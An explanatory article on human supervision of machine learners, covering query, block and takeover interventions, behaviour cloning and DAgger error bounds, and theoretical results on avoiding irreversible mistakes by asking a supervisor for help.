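# Human supervision of learning systems: how it makes training safer and why it tends to hold performance near the supervisor's level

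## How a person supervises a system while it learns

While a machine learns a task, a human supervisor may answer its requests for advice, stop an action before it takes effect, or take the controls for a while. Engineers use this kind of supervision where a machine's early mistakes can injure people or wreck equipment, as with cars and robots. It takes a lot of the supervisor's time, and a machine that learns this way often ends up only about as good as its supervisor.

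Suppose a car is learning to drive while a licensed driver sits at a second set of controls, as in a driving-school car. Many times a second, the car's computer receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which includes camera images, speed and the distance to the car in front. The computer then picks an *action*, such as a steering angle or a pressure on the brake. The rule it uses to get from state to action is the *policy*, usually a neural network whose numerical weights training can adjust. After each action, a program computes a *reward*, a single number that might go up for progress along the lane and down for a jerky turn.

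The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over a run. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it more exactly as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward received now.

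The car can learn in two basic ways. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries actions, and its policy shifts towards those that earn more reward. In *imitation learning*, its policy shifts towards what the driver does in the same state, so it needs no reward. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, fits a policy to recorded demonstrations, and the driver has nothing more to do once those are recorded.

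### Why trial and error is unsafe

A reinforcement learner has to try actions to find out how well they work. A common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the action that looks best the rest of the time. If ε is 0.05 and the car makes ten decisions a second, it acts randomly every two seconds on average. The method doesn't consider danger when it picks a random action, so it treats turning into oncoming traffic the same as turning slightly wide.

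"Model-free" learners do not build a model to predict what their actions will lead to. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, such a learner avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. They define a catastrophic action as one the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly for weeks, but it must never hit a pedestrian. García and Fernández add that some states are traps, which no later good behaviour can undo. Learning theory has the same problem, because most algorithms with formal performance guarantees essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

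A bigger penalty for crashing does not solve this, since the car has to crash before it can learn from the penalty. Practice in a simulator helps to the extent that the simulator resembles the road. Saunders and colleagues doubt that simulators are realistic enough for tasks that involve other people, because people often can't be simulated accurately and safety matters most in these tasks.

A person can also supervise by demonstration. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* describes a first version that did not learn from a driver. It trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads and then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. But a network trained on artificial pictures of gentle curves did badly when the real road bent sharply.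 So Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, put a person at the wheel, fed the network the live camera image and used the driver's current steering direction as the right answer. After about five minutes of training at roughly 4 miles per hour, the network could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so a recording of their driving contains no example of how to get back from the edge. A network trained on that recording will sometimes drift towards the edge when it drives alone. Pomerleau addressed this by shifting every camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and calculating the corrected steering for each. This works for a camera pointed at a road, but it does not solve the general problem of small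 errors that compound. Saunders and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning after the demonstrations can bring back catastrophic behaviour. A car that keeps learning by trial and error therefore still needs a person at a second set of controls.

### Query, block and takeover

The idea of a program that learns from outside advice is older than ALVINN; García and Fernández trace it to a 1959 proposal by John McCarthy. In 1992 Clouse and Utgoff gave a human teacher a simple interface for supplying an action to a reinforcement learner whenever the teacher thought it necessary. Clouse later developed a method in which the learner asks the teacher for help, which García and Fernández cite as Clouse (1997) and call "ask for help". *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) offered a general scheme that places a program between the learner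 and the world. Through this program, a person can change the states that reach the learner, the actions it sends out, or the rewards it receives. The person needs no access to the learner's inner workings, so the same set-up works with many learning algorithms. However, a learner not designed for the scheme cannot ask the person informative questions.

In practice a supervisor can reach the learner through three channels.

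**Query.** The learner asks for help, and the supervisor replies with the action they would take in the current state. In Clouse's method, the learner takes that action as though it had chosen it, receives the resulting reward, and updates its policy as usual. A query prevents a dangerous action if the learner asks in time and the advice is sound.

Clouse tried two strategies for deciding when a learner should ask for advice. In one, the learner asks at a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly through training. In the other, it asks when its highest and lowest *Q-values*, its estimates of the return that will follow each available action, are close together. García and Fernández object that in a maze the true values of neighbouring moves are nearly equal anyway, so a small gap there is a poor sign of doubt. In their own method, the learner asks when the current state is too far from any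 state it has stored. A sharp cut-off can bring the advice too late, and they later replaced it with a probability of following the teacher that rises gradually with distance. None of these rules catches every mistake. If the learner clearly prefers a wrong action in a state that looks familiar, neither its Q-values nor its distance from stored states will prompt it to ask.

The supervisor can **block** unacceptable actions by inspecting each proposed action before it is carried out. In Saunders and colleagues' version, the person substitutes a safe action and replaces the reward with a penalty. Abel and colleagues illustrate a different version on a grid with lava pits, where the goal is worth +1 and a pit is worth −200. When the learner tries to step into a pit, the program blocks the move without substituting another. The learner stays on the same square and receives a reward of −200 or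 lower.

The dangerous action is never carried out, and the learner still gets much the same lesson as if it had been. But the learner in the lava grid sees only a large penalty and no movement, with no sign that a person was responsible, and it still has to find out which of the other moves is good. Saunders and colleagues note that blocking requires the world to proceed slowly enough for a person to step in, which excludes tasks that are fast by nature. Blocking also requires a person to watch everything, so they train a classifier on the person's decisions and let it take over after the person leaves (results in Atari games come later).

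In a **takeover**, the supervisor controls the system for a stretch of time and then hands control back. García and Fernández describe a robot from Vidal and colleagues (2013) that works this way. When the robot does something wrong, the teacher presses a button on a wireless joystick. The robot receives a punishment signal, learns from it and gives up control. The teacher then drives it to a suitable position and presses a second button to resume learning. A takeover therefore at least signals to the learner that its recent behaviour was bad. If the system also records what the person does during the takeover, it gains demonstrations that start from situations the learner's mistakes led to, which ordinary good driving does not supply.

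Takeover protects less completely than blocking because the bad action has usually begun by the time the person reacts. For example, when a driver grabs the wheel, the car is already drifting, and the driver can prevent a collision only if there is enough time left.

A fixed rule often starts the exchange, rather than the learner choosing to query or the person choosing to block or take over. Clouse's learner requests help at evenly spaced intervals, and in a method from García and Fernández's survey, the learner asks for advice on reaching any state that someone has labelled unsafe beforehand. In another, by Walsh and colleagues (2011), the teacher gives a demonstration whenever the learner's return over an episode falls below a set level. The learner and teacher can also share control, as in Rosenstein and Barto's method, which takes a weighted average of their actions, a = k·a_E + (1 −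 k)·a_T, where a_E is the learner's exploratory action and a_T the teacher's. The learner has full control at k = 1 and the teacher at k = 0, and either of them can change k.

Either the person or the learner can start an intervention, and the choice largely determines who has to watch for trouble and what evidence they use. A person who watches constantly can catch dangers for which the learner has no warning signal, but this takes a lot of attention, and García and Fernández found no metric or rule for the best moment to step in. *Ask-AC* (2022) argues for having the learner request help because supervision by continuous monitoring or pre-defined rules is cumbersome and expensive. Relying on requests saves the person's attention only if the learner asks for help at the dangerous moments.

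### Safety during training and safety afterwards

"Safe reinforcement learning" can mean safety during learning, safety of the finished policy, or both, and García and Fernández deliberately define it to cover all three. They observe that most methods that build caution into the learner's objective aim for a safe final policy and do not try to make exploration safe.

A small experiment by Abel and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. They used Catcher, a simplified relative of the video game Pong, and declared it a catastrophe for the paddle to exceed a speed limit. One learner had a blocker that stopped every such action. The other had only the large negative reward. After 400,000 actions the unblocked learner performed nearly as well on average as the blocked one, so someone who tested only the finished policies would have seen little between them. Over the whole of training,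 however, its total return was around five times worse. (The blocker was a short program that checked the speed, which says nothing about how reliably a tired human would have done the job.)

Conversely, a policy may take no bad actions during training because a supervisor blocks them all, yet still propose bad actions after the supervisor leaves. Saunders and colleagues therefore keep their learned blocker on permanently.

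Supervision during learning also differs from human approval of a deployed system's decisions, although both are called "human in the loop". *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), separates execution from training. In execution, new information can change the robot's next action but not the model's parameters. Training changes the parameters, and therefore later decisions. A bank clerk who rejects a program's loan recommendation changes the outcome of one application, but the program will make the same recommendation for an identical application tomorrow unless somebody retrains it on the clerk's decisions. The driver beside the learning car is there both to prevent a crash and to change the car's policy.

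### What expert level means

*Expert level* here means the average return that the supervisor gets when doing the task alone. It is the measure used to judge whether a learner ends up "about as good as the supervisor". If the driver covers a test route twenty times without the computer and averages 80 points, expert level on that route is 80.

Expert level means the driver's average score, including lapses, even if the best run scored 95. The training data includes those lapses too. Pomerleau allowed for drivers briefly steering the wrong way by replacing some of ALVINN's stored examples at random, so that such errors would not accumulate. Theoretical results on learning from people also tend to concern averages. A blog note, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, summarises one by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Their method builds a model of a machine from data on a human operating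 it, then finds a good policy for that model. Under certain assumptions, the policy's expected performance is near the human's.

A return higher than the expert's is also possible. Some policy might score 120 on the same route, even if no human driver has ever come close to that. A learner that scores 80 has then matched its supervisor but is still 40 points short of what the task allows. When a paper reports low *regret*, meaning a small shortfall from some standard, the reader has to check which standard it used.

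The most important distinction for supervision is between doing a task well and seeing that something is about to go wrong. A mediocre driver can still shout "brake" in time. Saunders and colleagues chose game catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, and the overseer needed no skill at the game to prevent them. Abel and colleagues prove that a supervisor can block bad actions with only approximate knowledge of their values. Suppose the supervisor's estimate of every action's value is off by at most β, and the supervisor blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The best action is never blocked, because at worst its own estimate is β too low and a rival's is β too high. A bad action can also get through, but only if its true value is within 4β of the best action's.

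If β is 5 points and the best action is truly worth 100, the supervisor might rate that action at 95 and therefore block everything rated below 85. An action truly worth 80 could then be rated 85 and allowed, but nothing worse could. Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the learner's whole policy, but their proof covers only one poor choice followed by the best possible play. A learner that made such a choice at every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ) in total. Still, a supervisor with rough knowledge can rule out the worst actions and leave the best one available, even if the supervisor would never have chosen it.

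This works less well when the danger builds up slowly. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car with a lot of momentum, which cannot stop in time once the obstacle is close. The person has to recognise the danger well before impact, which is much easier for a good driver.

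## Mathematical results on small errors that compound

A policy trained to copy a good driver can match the driver's actions in 999 of 1,000 recorded states and still leave the road. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the car ends up 20 centimetres off its usual line. The recordings contain few examples from that position, so a second error is more likely than the first. The second error takes the car to the edge of the lane, where the policy's steering is close to guesswork.

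This is *compounding error*. It comes from *distribution shift*, a difference between the states a policy trained on and the states it meets when it runs. A program that reads handwritten digits one at a time doesn't have this problem, because misreading one digit doesn't affect which digit comes next. In driving, however, each action helps determine the next state. Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early fix for one kind of distribution shift. Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much distribution shift can hurt performance in general in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

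### The bound for behaviour cloning

Take a run of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning the probability that it picks a different action from the supervisor, averaged over the states the supervisor visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, Ross and Bagnell's bound is

J(clone) ≤ J(supervisor) + T²ε.

Until its first error, the clone does what the supervisor would have done, so it visits the supervisor's states and the error rate ε applies. The probability of an error in the T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the first error, the clone may be in a state that the recordings don't cover, and ε doesn't measure its behaviour there. In the worst case, every remaining step has the full cost of 1, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

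For a car that makes ten decisions a second, T = 1,000 is 100 seconds of driving. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 1,000. That is already the maximum possible total for a run of 1,000 steps, so in this case the bound rules nothing out.

The true cost can be lower and still grow much faster than the length of the run. If the car goes into a ditch at its first error and every step from then on costs 1, the expected cost is about 107 over 500 steps and about 368 over 1,000, so doubling the length of the drive more than triples the expected cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a less drastic example from Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training, the program always receives the correct previous item. If it errs once in 1,000 predictions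 under those conditions, the formula for this example gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 items when the program has to use its own predictions as input.

### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect the supervisor's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), goes like this:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy at all.
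2. Run the current policy for T steps, one or more times. Optionally, let the supervisor choose the action at a random fraction β of the steps.
3. Have the supervisor label every state in those runs with the action they would take there.
4. Add the labelled states to the dataset, keeping all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

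Usually β is 1 in the first round, so the supervisor does all the driving and the first trained policy is an ordinary behaviour clone. In the second round, this clone drives. When it drifts towards the edge of the lane, the supervisor labels each moment with the steering that would bring the car back. The next policy trains on these examples as well as the ordinary driving.

Training on the whole dataset preserves the policy's ability to drive in the middle of the lane and is also required for the mathematical guarantee. Choosing, in each round, the policy that best fits all the data so far is called follow-the-leader. For strongly convex loss functions, this is a *no-regret* method, which means that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. If the average error over the rounds is low, at least one of the policies must have a low error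 rate in the states it reaches by itself.

For that policy, Ross and colleagues prove that

J(learner) ≤ J(supervisor) + uTε + a constant,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor drives from then on. The proof compares two runs in which the learner drives up to step t. In one, the supervisor takes over at step t. In the other, the learner also chooses the action at step t, and the supervisor takes over just after. If the learner picks the supervisor's action, the two runs have the same expected cost, and otherwise the second costs at most u more. Moving the handover back one step at a time turns a run driven entirely by the supervisor into one driven entirely by the learner. Each of the T moves adds at most u times the probability of an error at that step, which makes uTε in total.

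Suppose recovering from one error adds as much loss as five steps at maximum loss, so u = 5. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, uTε is 5, compared with 1,000 for cloning.

But the two bounds use ε for different quantities. In the cloning bound, it is the error rate in states the supervisor visits, while in DAgger's it is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve across the states from all the rounds, including those at the edge of the lane and beyond. Because these states are more varied, a network that errs once in 1,000 frames in the middle of the lane might err once in 100 over the whole set, which would make DAgger's bound 50. The guarantee also requires on the order of uT rounds, or about 5,000 here before constants and logarithmic factors, although Ross and colleagues ran only 20 in their video-game tests.

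DAgger's advantage depends on u being small. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, the supervisor cannot recover, so u is close to T and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. The guarantee is therefore weakest for catastrophic errors, which a supervisor is mainly there to prevent.

### Why DAgger does not make training safe

While DAgger collects labels, the learner drives, and the supervisor's answers go into the dataset without affecting the steering. A method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) even lets the learner finish each run before it requests labels in one batch, so those labels cannot prevent a crash during the run.

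DAgger can make the finished policy safer, but it does not protect anyone during training. The second round is especially risky because an ordinary clone is driving, with all the compounding error that the T²ε bound allows. In a racing game, the software puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a crash on a real road can't be undone. The guarantee doesn't rule out such crashes, because it concerns the best policy of the series, or the average over many rounds, and either can be good even when the early rounds were terrible.

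Letting the supervisor choose some of the actions only partly reduces the danger. Ross and colleagues suggest it mainly to improve the data, since early policies may make many mistakes and reach states that no longer matter once the policy improves. The method also picks the supervisor's steps at random, regardless of when danger arises. If β, the probability that the supervisor chooses a given action, is one half, the learner still has a one-in-eight chance of choosing all of the next three actions.

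The average of β over the rounds must also shrink towards zero, or the dataset will not represent the states the learner reaches alone. When the supervisor acts more often to protect the car, the data resembles those states less. The proof limits the difference between the mixed runs and the learner's own runs to 2Tβ, which is informative only when β is below 1/T. In a run of 1,000 steps, this means the supervisor must average less than one action.

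*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that frequent switching also makes the system oscillate, and that experts then struggle to give useful corrections. Gated variants of DAgger address the danger more directly by giving the supervisor control when a state looks unsafe. The driving experiments below include some of these variants.

### When cloning does as well as querying

The T²ε bound was long a standard argument for querying a supervisor during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the argument is incomplete. The bound starts from a given error rate. They asked how well a clone does after n recorded runs, and found conditions under which longer runs do not make the answer worse:

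- The supervisor's policy is one of those that the learner's network can represent.
- The supervisor is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state.
- The clone trains with the *log loss*, which penalises it by −log p when it gave probability p to the supervisor's action.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, so the number of candidate policies does not grow with the length of the run.
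- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and some R that does not grow with its length either.

The clone's expected shortfall from the supervisor is then at most of order R·log K / n, where K is the number of candidate policies. Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to learners that query. Under these conditions, querying therefore has no general advantage in the number of runs the supervisor must label.

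A small calculation shows why the length of the run doesn't matter. Suppose the network can represent a million policies, including the driver's. If a policy departs from the driver's at some point in 2% of runs, the probability that it matches all 1,000 recorded runs is 0.98 to the power 1,000, or about two in a billion. Even with a million policies that depart this often, the chance that any of them matches every recording is below 1 in 500. A clone that matches every recording therefore almost certainly matches the driver from start to finish in at least 98% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

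If each run either succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the clone loses at most 0.02 on average. If each of 1,000 steps can earn a reward of 1, R is 1,000 and the average loss is at most 20. This limit grows in proportion to T, not T². The classical bound still holds, but it is loose here because it multiplies the error rate per step by T to get the chance of an error somewhere in the run, whereas whole recordings limit that chance directly.

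When the supervisor's actions vary at random, the clone's shortfall also does not explicitly depend on task length, but the bound on it shrinks only as one over the square root of n. Foster and colleagues also describe cases where querying the supervisor still helps. One is when the supervisor gives more information than a single action, such as the future loss from each option, as in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014).

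### What happens without these assumptions

Several of these assumptions fail for a human driving a car. Most obviously, steering is continuous. A clone can copy a chess move exactly, but it will not exactly match a steering angle of 2.37 degrees, so by Foster and colleagues' measure it departs from the driver almost immediately.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the clone's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps if its policy and the supervisor's are both smooth and deterministic. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. Their proof uses two systems that need different corrections. The clone cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in, and imitating the supervisor well on the recorded states destabilises one of them. In a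 simulation of a system they built to be hard, sending no control signal eventually did better than any learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also find two remedies. Recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states can make plain cloning work, which fits Pomerleau's experience with shifted images. Committing to several actions at a time, known as action chunking, also helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. But for some unstable systems, no method that learns only from the supervisor's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error, which is a stronger reason for querying the supervisor than the T²ε bound.

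*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who acts as intended with probability 1 − η and otherwise has a lapse, taking an action drawn from some noise distribution. It compares the learner with the supervisor without lapses, which is a higher standard than the supervisor's actual performance. Once η exceeds roughly 1/T, where T is the number of steps in a recording, the number of recordings that cloning needs grows exponentially with T. If the supervisor lapses at 1% of steps, only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps contains no lapse.

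A learner that queries the supervisor in the states it reaches itself needs a number of rounds that grows only with T². This result assumes the learner knows how often the supervisor lapses and what the lapses look like. Nobody knows this exactly for a human driver. Sriraman and colleagues can drop the assumption when the intended policy is deterministic and the lapses are limited. They tested their method on modular addition and school mathematics problems, using an artificially corrupted expert as the supervisor instead of a person.

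The driver's policy may also be too complicated for the car's network to represent. A driver might choose between two equally good lanes out of habit, and a learner that only needs to match the driver's average return doesn't need to copy the habit. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes only that the network can represent the driver's *value function*, which is the expected return after each action if the driver makes every later decision.

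They prove that, under that assumption alone, a learner that can query the supervisor can match it with a number of queries that does not depend on how complicated the supervisor's policy is. Learning from recordings cannot achieve this in general. In simulated control tasks, their algorithm outperformed cloning and DAgger by the most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the bound on the number of queries it needs grows with at least the fifth power of T.

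The comparison also depends on how one counts the supervisor's work. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labelled states. In STAGGER, their variant of DAgger, the learner does a run, the supervisor labels one randomly chosen state from it, and the policy updates immediately. If a live label costs C times as much as a recorded one, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, which is 200 for R = 1,000 and u = 5. In four simulated robot tasks, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Trained networks supplied the labels in these experiments.

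STAGGER saves the supervisor's time, but it does so by running the learner more. DAgger can collect 1,000 labels from a single run of 1,000 steps, while STAGGER needs 1,000 runs with the learner in control.

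## Mathematical results on mistakes that cannot be undone

DAgger's guarantee is weakest when a single wrong action causes damage the supervisor cannot undo. Other researchers focus on such mistakes and try to prove that a learner that can ask for help will avoid them and need less help over time.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions. One leads to a state called Heaven, where every later step earns a reward of 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every later step earns 0. The learner cannot leave either state and cannot tell at the start which action leads where. Plaut and colleagues use this "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why a learner without help cannot have a useful guarantee.

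The two actions are left and right. In one possible world, left leads to Heaven, and in the other, right does. Every strategy goes left with some probability p. The learner therefore ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and one of these is always at least one half. Over 1,000 steps, a learner in Hell earns 999 less than one in Heaven, so in one of the two worlds the expected loss is at least 499.5. The loss grows with the length of the run. An option to wait wouldn't help, because a learner that waits finds out nothing and never gets to Heaven.

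A single query settles it. If the supervisor knows the way to Heaven, the learner asks once, copies the answer and loses nothing.

Most learning theory leaves out mistakes that cannot be undone. Some theorems assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, and others return it to the start at regular intervals. A third approach compares the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, a learner trapped where all its remaining actions are equally bad is performing perfectly.

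Even this lenient standard is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies learners that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every world a computer program could describe, their expected future reward approaches the best still available to them. Suppose such a learner stops trying some sequence of actions, such as driving off a cliff. Some describable world matches everything the learner has seen so far, but one more try there would bring the highest possible reward forever. To do well in that world too, the learner has to keep trying everything.

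If each try has at least some fixed chance of destroying the learner, one eventually will, unless the learner loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the real world has no Heaven, meaning no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, as an asymptotically optimal learner would have.

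### How small risks add up

When a mistake cannot be undone, a learner's chance of getting through a whole run is the product of its chances of getting through each round. If it avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in each round, it gets through 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 0.9999 per round, the probability is about 90%. A car that makes ten decisions a second must keep the risk per decision below about three in a million to have a 90% chance of getting through an hour without catastrophe.

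When mistakes can be catastrophic, total regret must therefore go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Theorists usually require only *sublinear* regret, which means that the total grows more slowly than T, so the average per round goes to zero. A learner that makes √T serious mistakes meets this weaker standard, yet it makes about 32 of them in 1,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million.

The total risk can be smaller for a longer run because the designer fixes the run's length beforehand. If the car has to drive for a million rounds instead of a thousand, the designer makes it more cautious from the first round. Within either run, the total still can't shrink as more rounds go by.

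### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out when a learner can meet this stricter aim. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or queries the supervisor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner never observes this probability, because in real life we see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the learner's.

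Their first result is that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds, regret approaches 1, its highest possible value, in the worst case. The learner is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the supervisor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses a situation described by a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose the number is how wet the road is, and its range is divided into 10,000 narrow bands. In each band, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the band's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies from band to band without any pattern, so a query in one band gives no information about the next.

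Suppose the learner has a million rounds and 1,000 queries. It can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 of the 10,000 bands. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time, taking about 450,000 wrong actions. These carry an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 each, but together they reduce the learner's chance of getting through all the rounds to about 1 in 77,000. The proof requires many more bands than queries and many fewer bands than rounds. With as many bands as rounds, each risk would be so small that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of getting through.

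Plaut and colleagues then add assumptions that make success possible. Under one of them, *local generalisation*, using the supervisor's action for situation x′ in situation x is worse than using the supervisor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number. For example, if L is 0.001 per metre and two situations differ only by 2 metres in the distance to the car in front, using the supervisor's action for one situation in the other adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

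The wet-road example satisfies this condition, so local generalisation isn't enough by itself. There must also be a limit on how complicated the supervisor's policy can be. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the candidate policies can produce every possible combination of answers. Take the rule "brake if the car in front is nearer than some distance". For a single gap of 20 metres, one version requires braking and another doesn't. For gaps of 20 and 40 metres, no version requires braking at 40 but not at 20, so the VC dimension is 1. In the wet-road example, the VC dimension is 10,000 and grows with the length of the run.

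A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated, meaning that no group of them is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. If the situations can come in any order, even one an opponent picks to confuse the learner, the proof requires a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, to be finite. The braking rule fails this test because an opponent could always choose a gap between the ones the learner already knows about.

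The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a list of candidate policies, all with equal weight.
2. In some rounds, picked at random, query the supervisor and reduce the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
3. In the remaining rounds, pick a candidate at random, with heavier ones more likely, and see which action it proposes.
4. Before acting, look through the stored situations in which the supervisor chose that same action, and find the one most like the present situation.
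5. If even that one is further away than a set distance, query the supervisor, do what they say and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Step 2 keeps the number of mistakes low, and steps 4 and 5 limit the harm from each. When the learner acts wrongly, the supervisor has chosen that action in a similar situation, so by local generalisation the action can't be much more dangerous than the right one. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner queries the supervisor go to zero as the run gets longer.

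This algorithm can catch a wrong action in a familiar-looking state, unlike García and Fernández's distance rule, because it compares the situation only with those in which the supervisor chose the proposed action. Suppose the learner has stored many scenes like the present one, and the supervisor braked in all of them. If a candidate policy proposes to accelerate, the nearest scene in which the supervisor accelerated may be far away, in which case the learner asks the supervisor for help.

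### From avoiding catastrophe to doing the task

A learner can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, like a car that never leaves the garage, so in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues also require the learner to collect reward, in one long run without resets. They define regret as the difference in expected total reward between two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the supervisor and one by the learner. If the supervisor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, regret includes all the reward the learner misses afterwards. If the supervisor is mediocre, however, the learner only has to perform about as well as the supervisor to keep regret low.

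The proof has three steps, and each turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. An example with a million rounds, in which a single number describes the situation, shows how the steps fit together.

An algorithm that normally sees the supervisor's action after every round can instead query the supervisor in a random sample of rounds and learn only from those. For a run of a million rounds, the sample in the proof is about 31,600, or about one round in 32. A learner that makes 5 mistakes in the sampled rounds therefore makes about 158 over the whole run.

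**From occasional queries to avoiding catastrophe.** With the check for unfamiliar situations added, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, because the distance limit in this example is 0.001 and L = 1. The 158 mistakes therefore add at most 0.158 in total.

**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The third step leaves the algorithm unchanged. Since the learner never observes payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation, including one that counts missing the good states the supervisor would have reached as a catastrophe. At any round, the learner's chance of having missed them is at most 0.158 higher than the supervisor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learner earns at most about 0.158 less per round than the supervisor, or 158,000 less over the million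 rounds.

In general, if n numbers describe the situation, both the regret and the number of queries grow in proportion to T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), apart from some further factors. The power is always below 1, so both grow more slowly than time. But for large n it is only just below 1, as the values for a million steps show:

| Numbers describing the situation (n) | Exponent | T^exponent for T = 1,000,000 | Share of all steps | Increase in run length needed to halve the share |
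|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 31,600 | 3.2% | 16 times |
| 3 | 7/8 | about 178,000 | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 | 53% | about 4 million times |

With ten numbers, a learner would need about 10³³ steps to get the share down to the 3.2% that it reaches in a million steps with one number. The other factors raise the bound further. One of them contains the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps. Multiplying 534,000 by 14 gives over 7 million, but the learner can't lose more than 1 million in total, so the bound gives no information for a run of this length.

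The exponent is so high because the learner needs stored answers near every situation it might meet. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and the answers are a tenth apart, covering one dimension takes ten answers and covering ten dimensions takes ten billion. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions. Ortner and Ryabko got the same exponent in 2012 for a problem in which the learner can recover from any mistake, so irreversibility is not the cause. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of queries, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

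### A learner that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes another approach, which doesn't use a measure of similarity. The learner considers many *world-models*, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a number β, then picks the policy whose worst-case result across those models is best.

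Suppose a learner is driving a car behind a slow lorry and has three models of the road ahead, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Overtaking is worth 0.9 under the first model and 0.8 under the second, but 0 under the third, in which another car is coming the other way. Staying behind the lorry is worth 0.5 under all three. If β is 0.85, the learner considers only the first two models. The worst case for overtaking is then 0.8, so it overtakes. If β is 0.95, it must also consider the third model, which lowers the worst case for overtaking to 0, so it stays behind the lorry.

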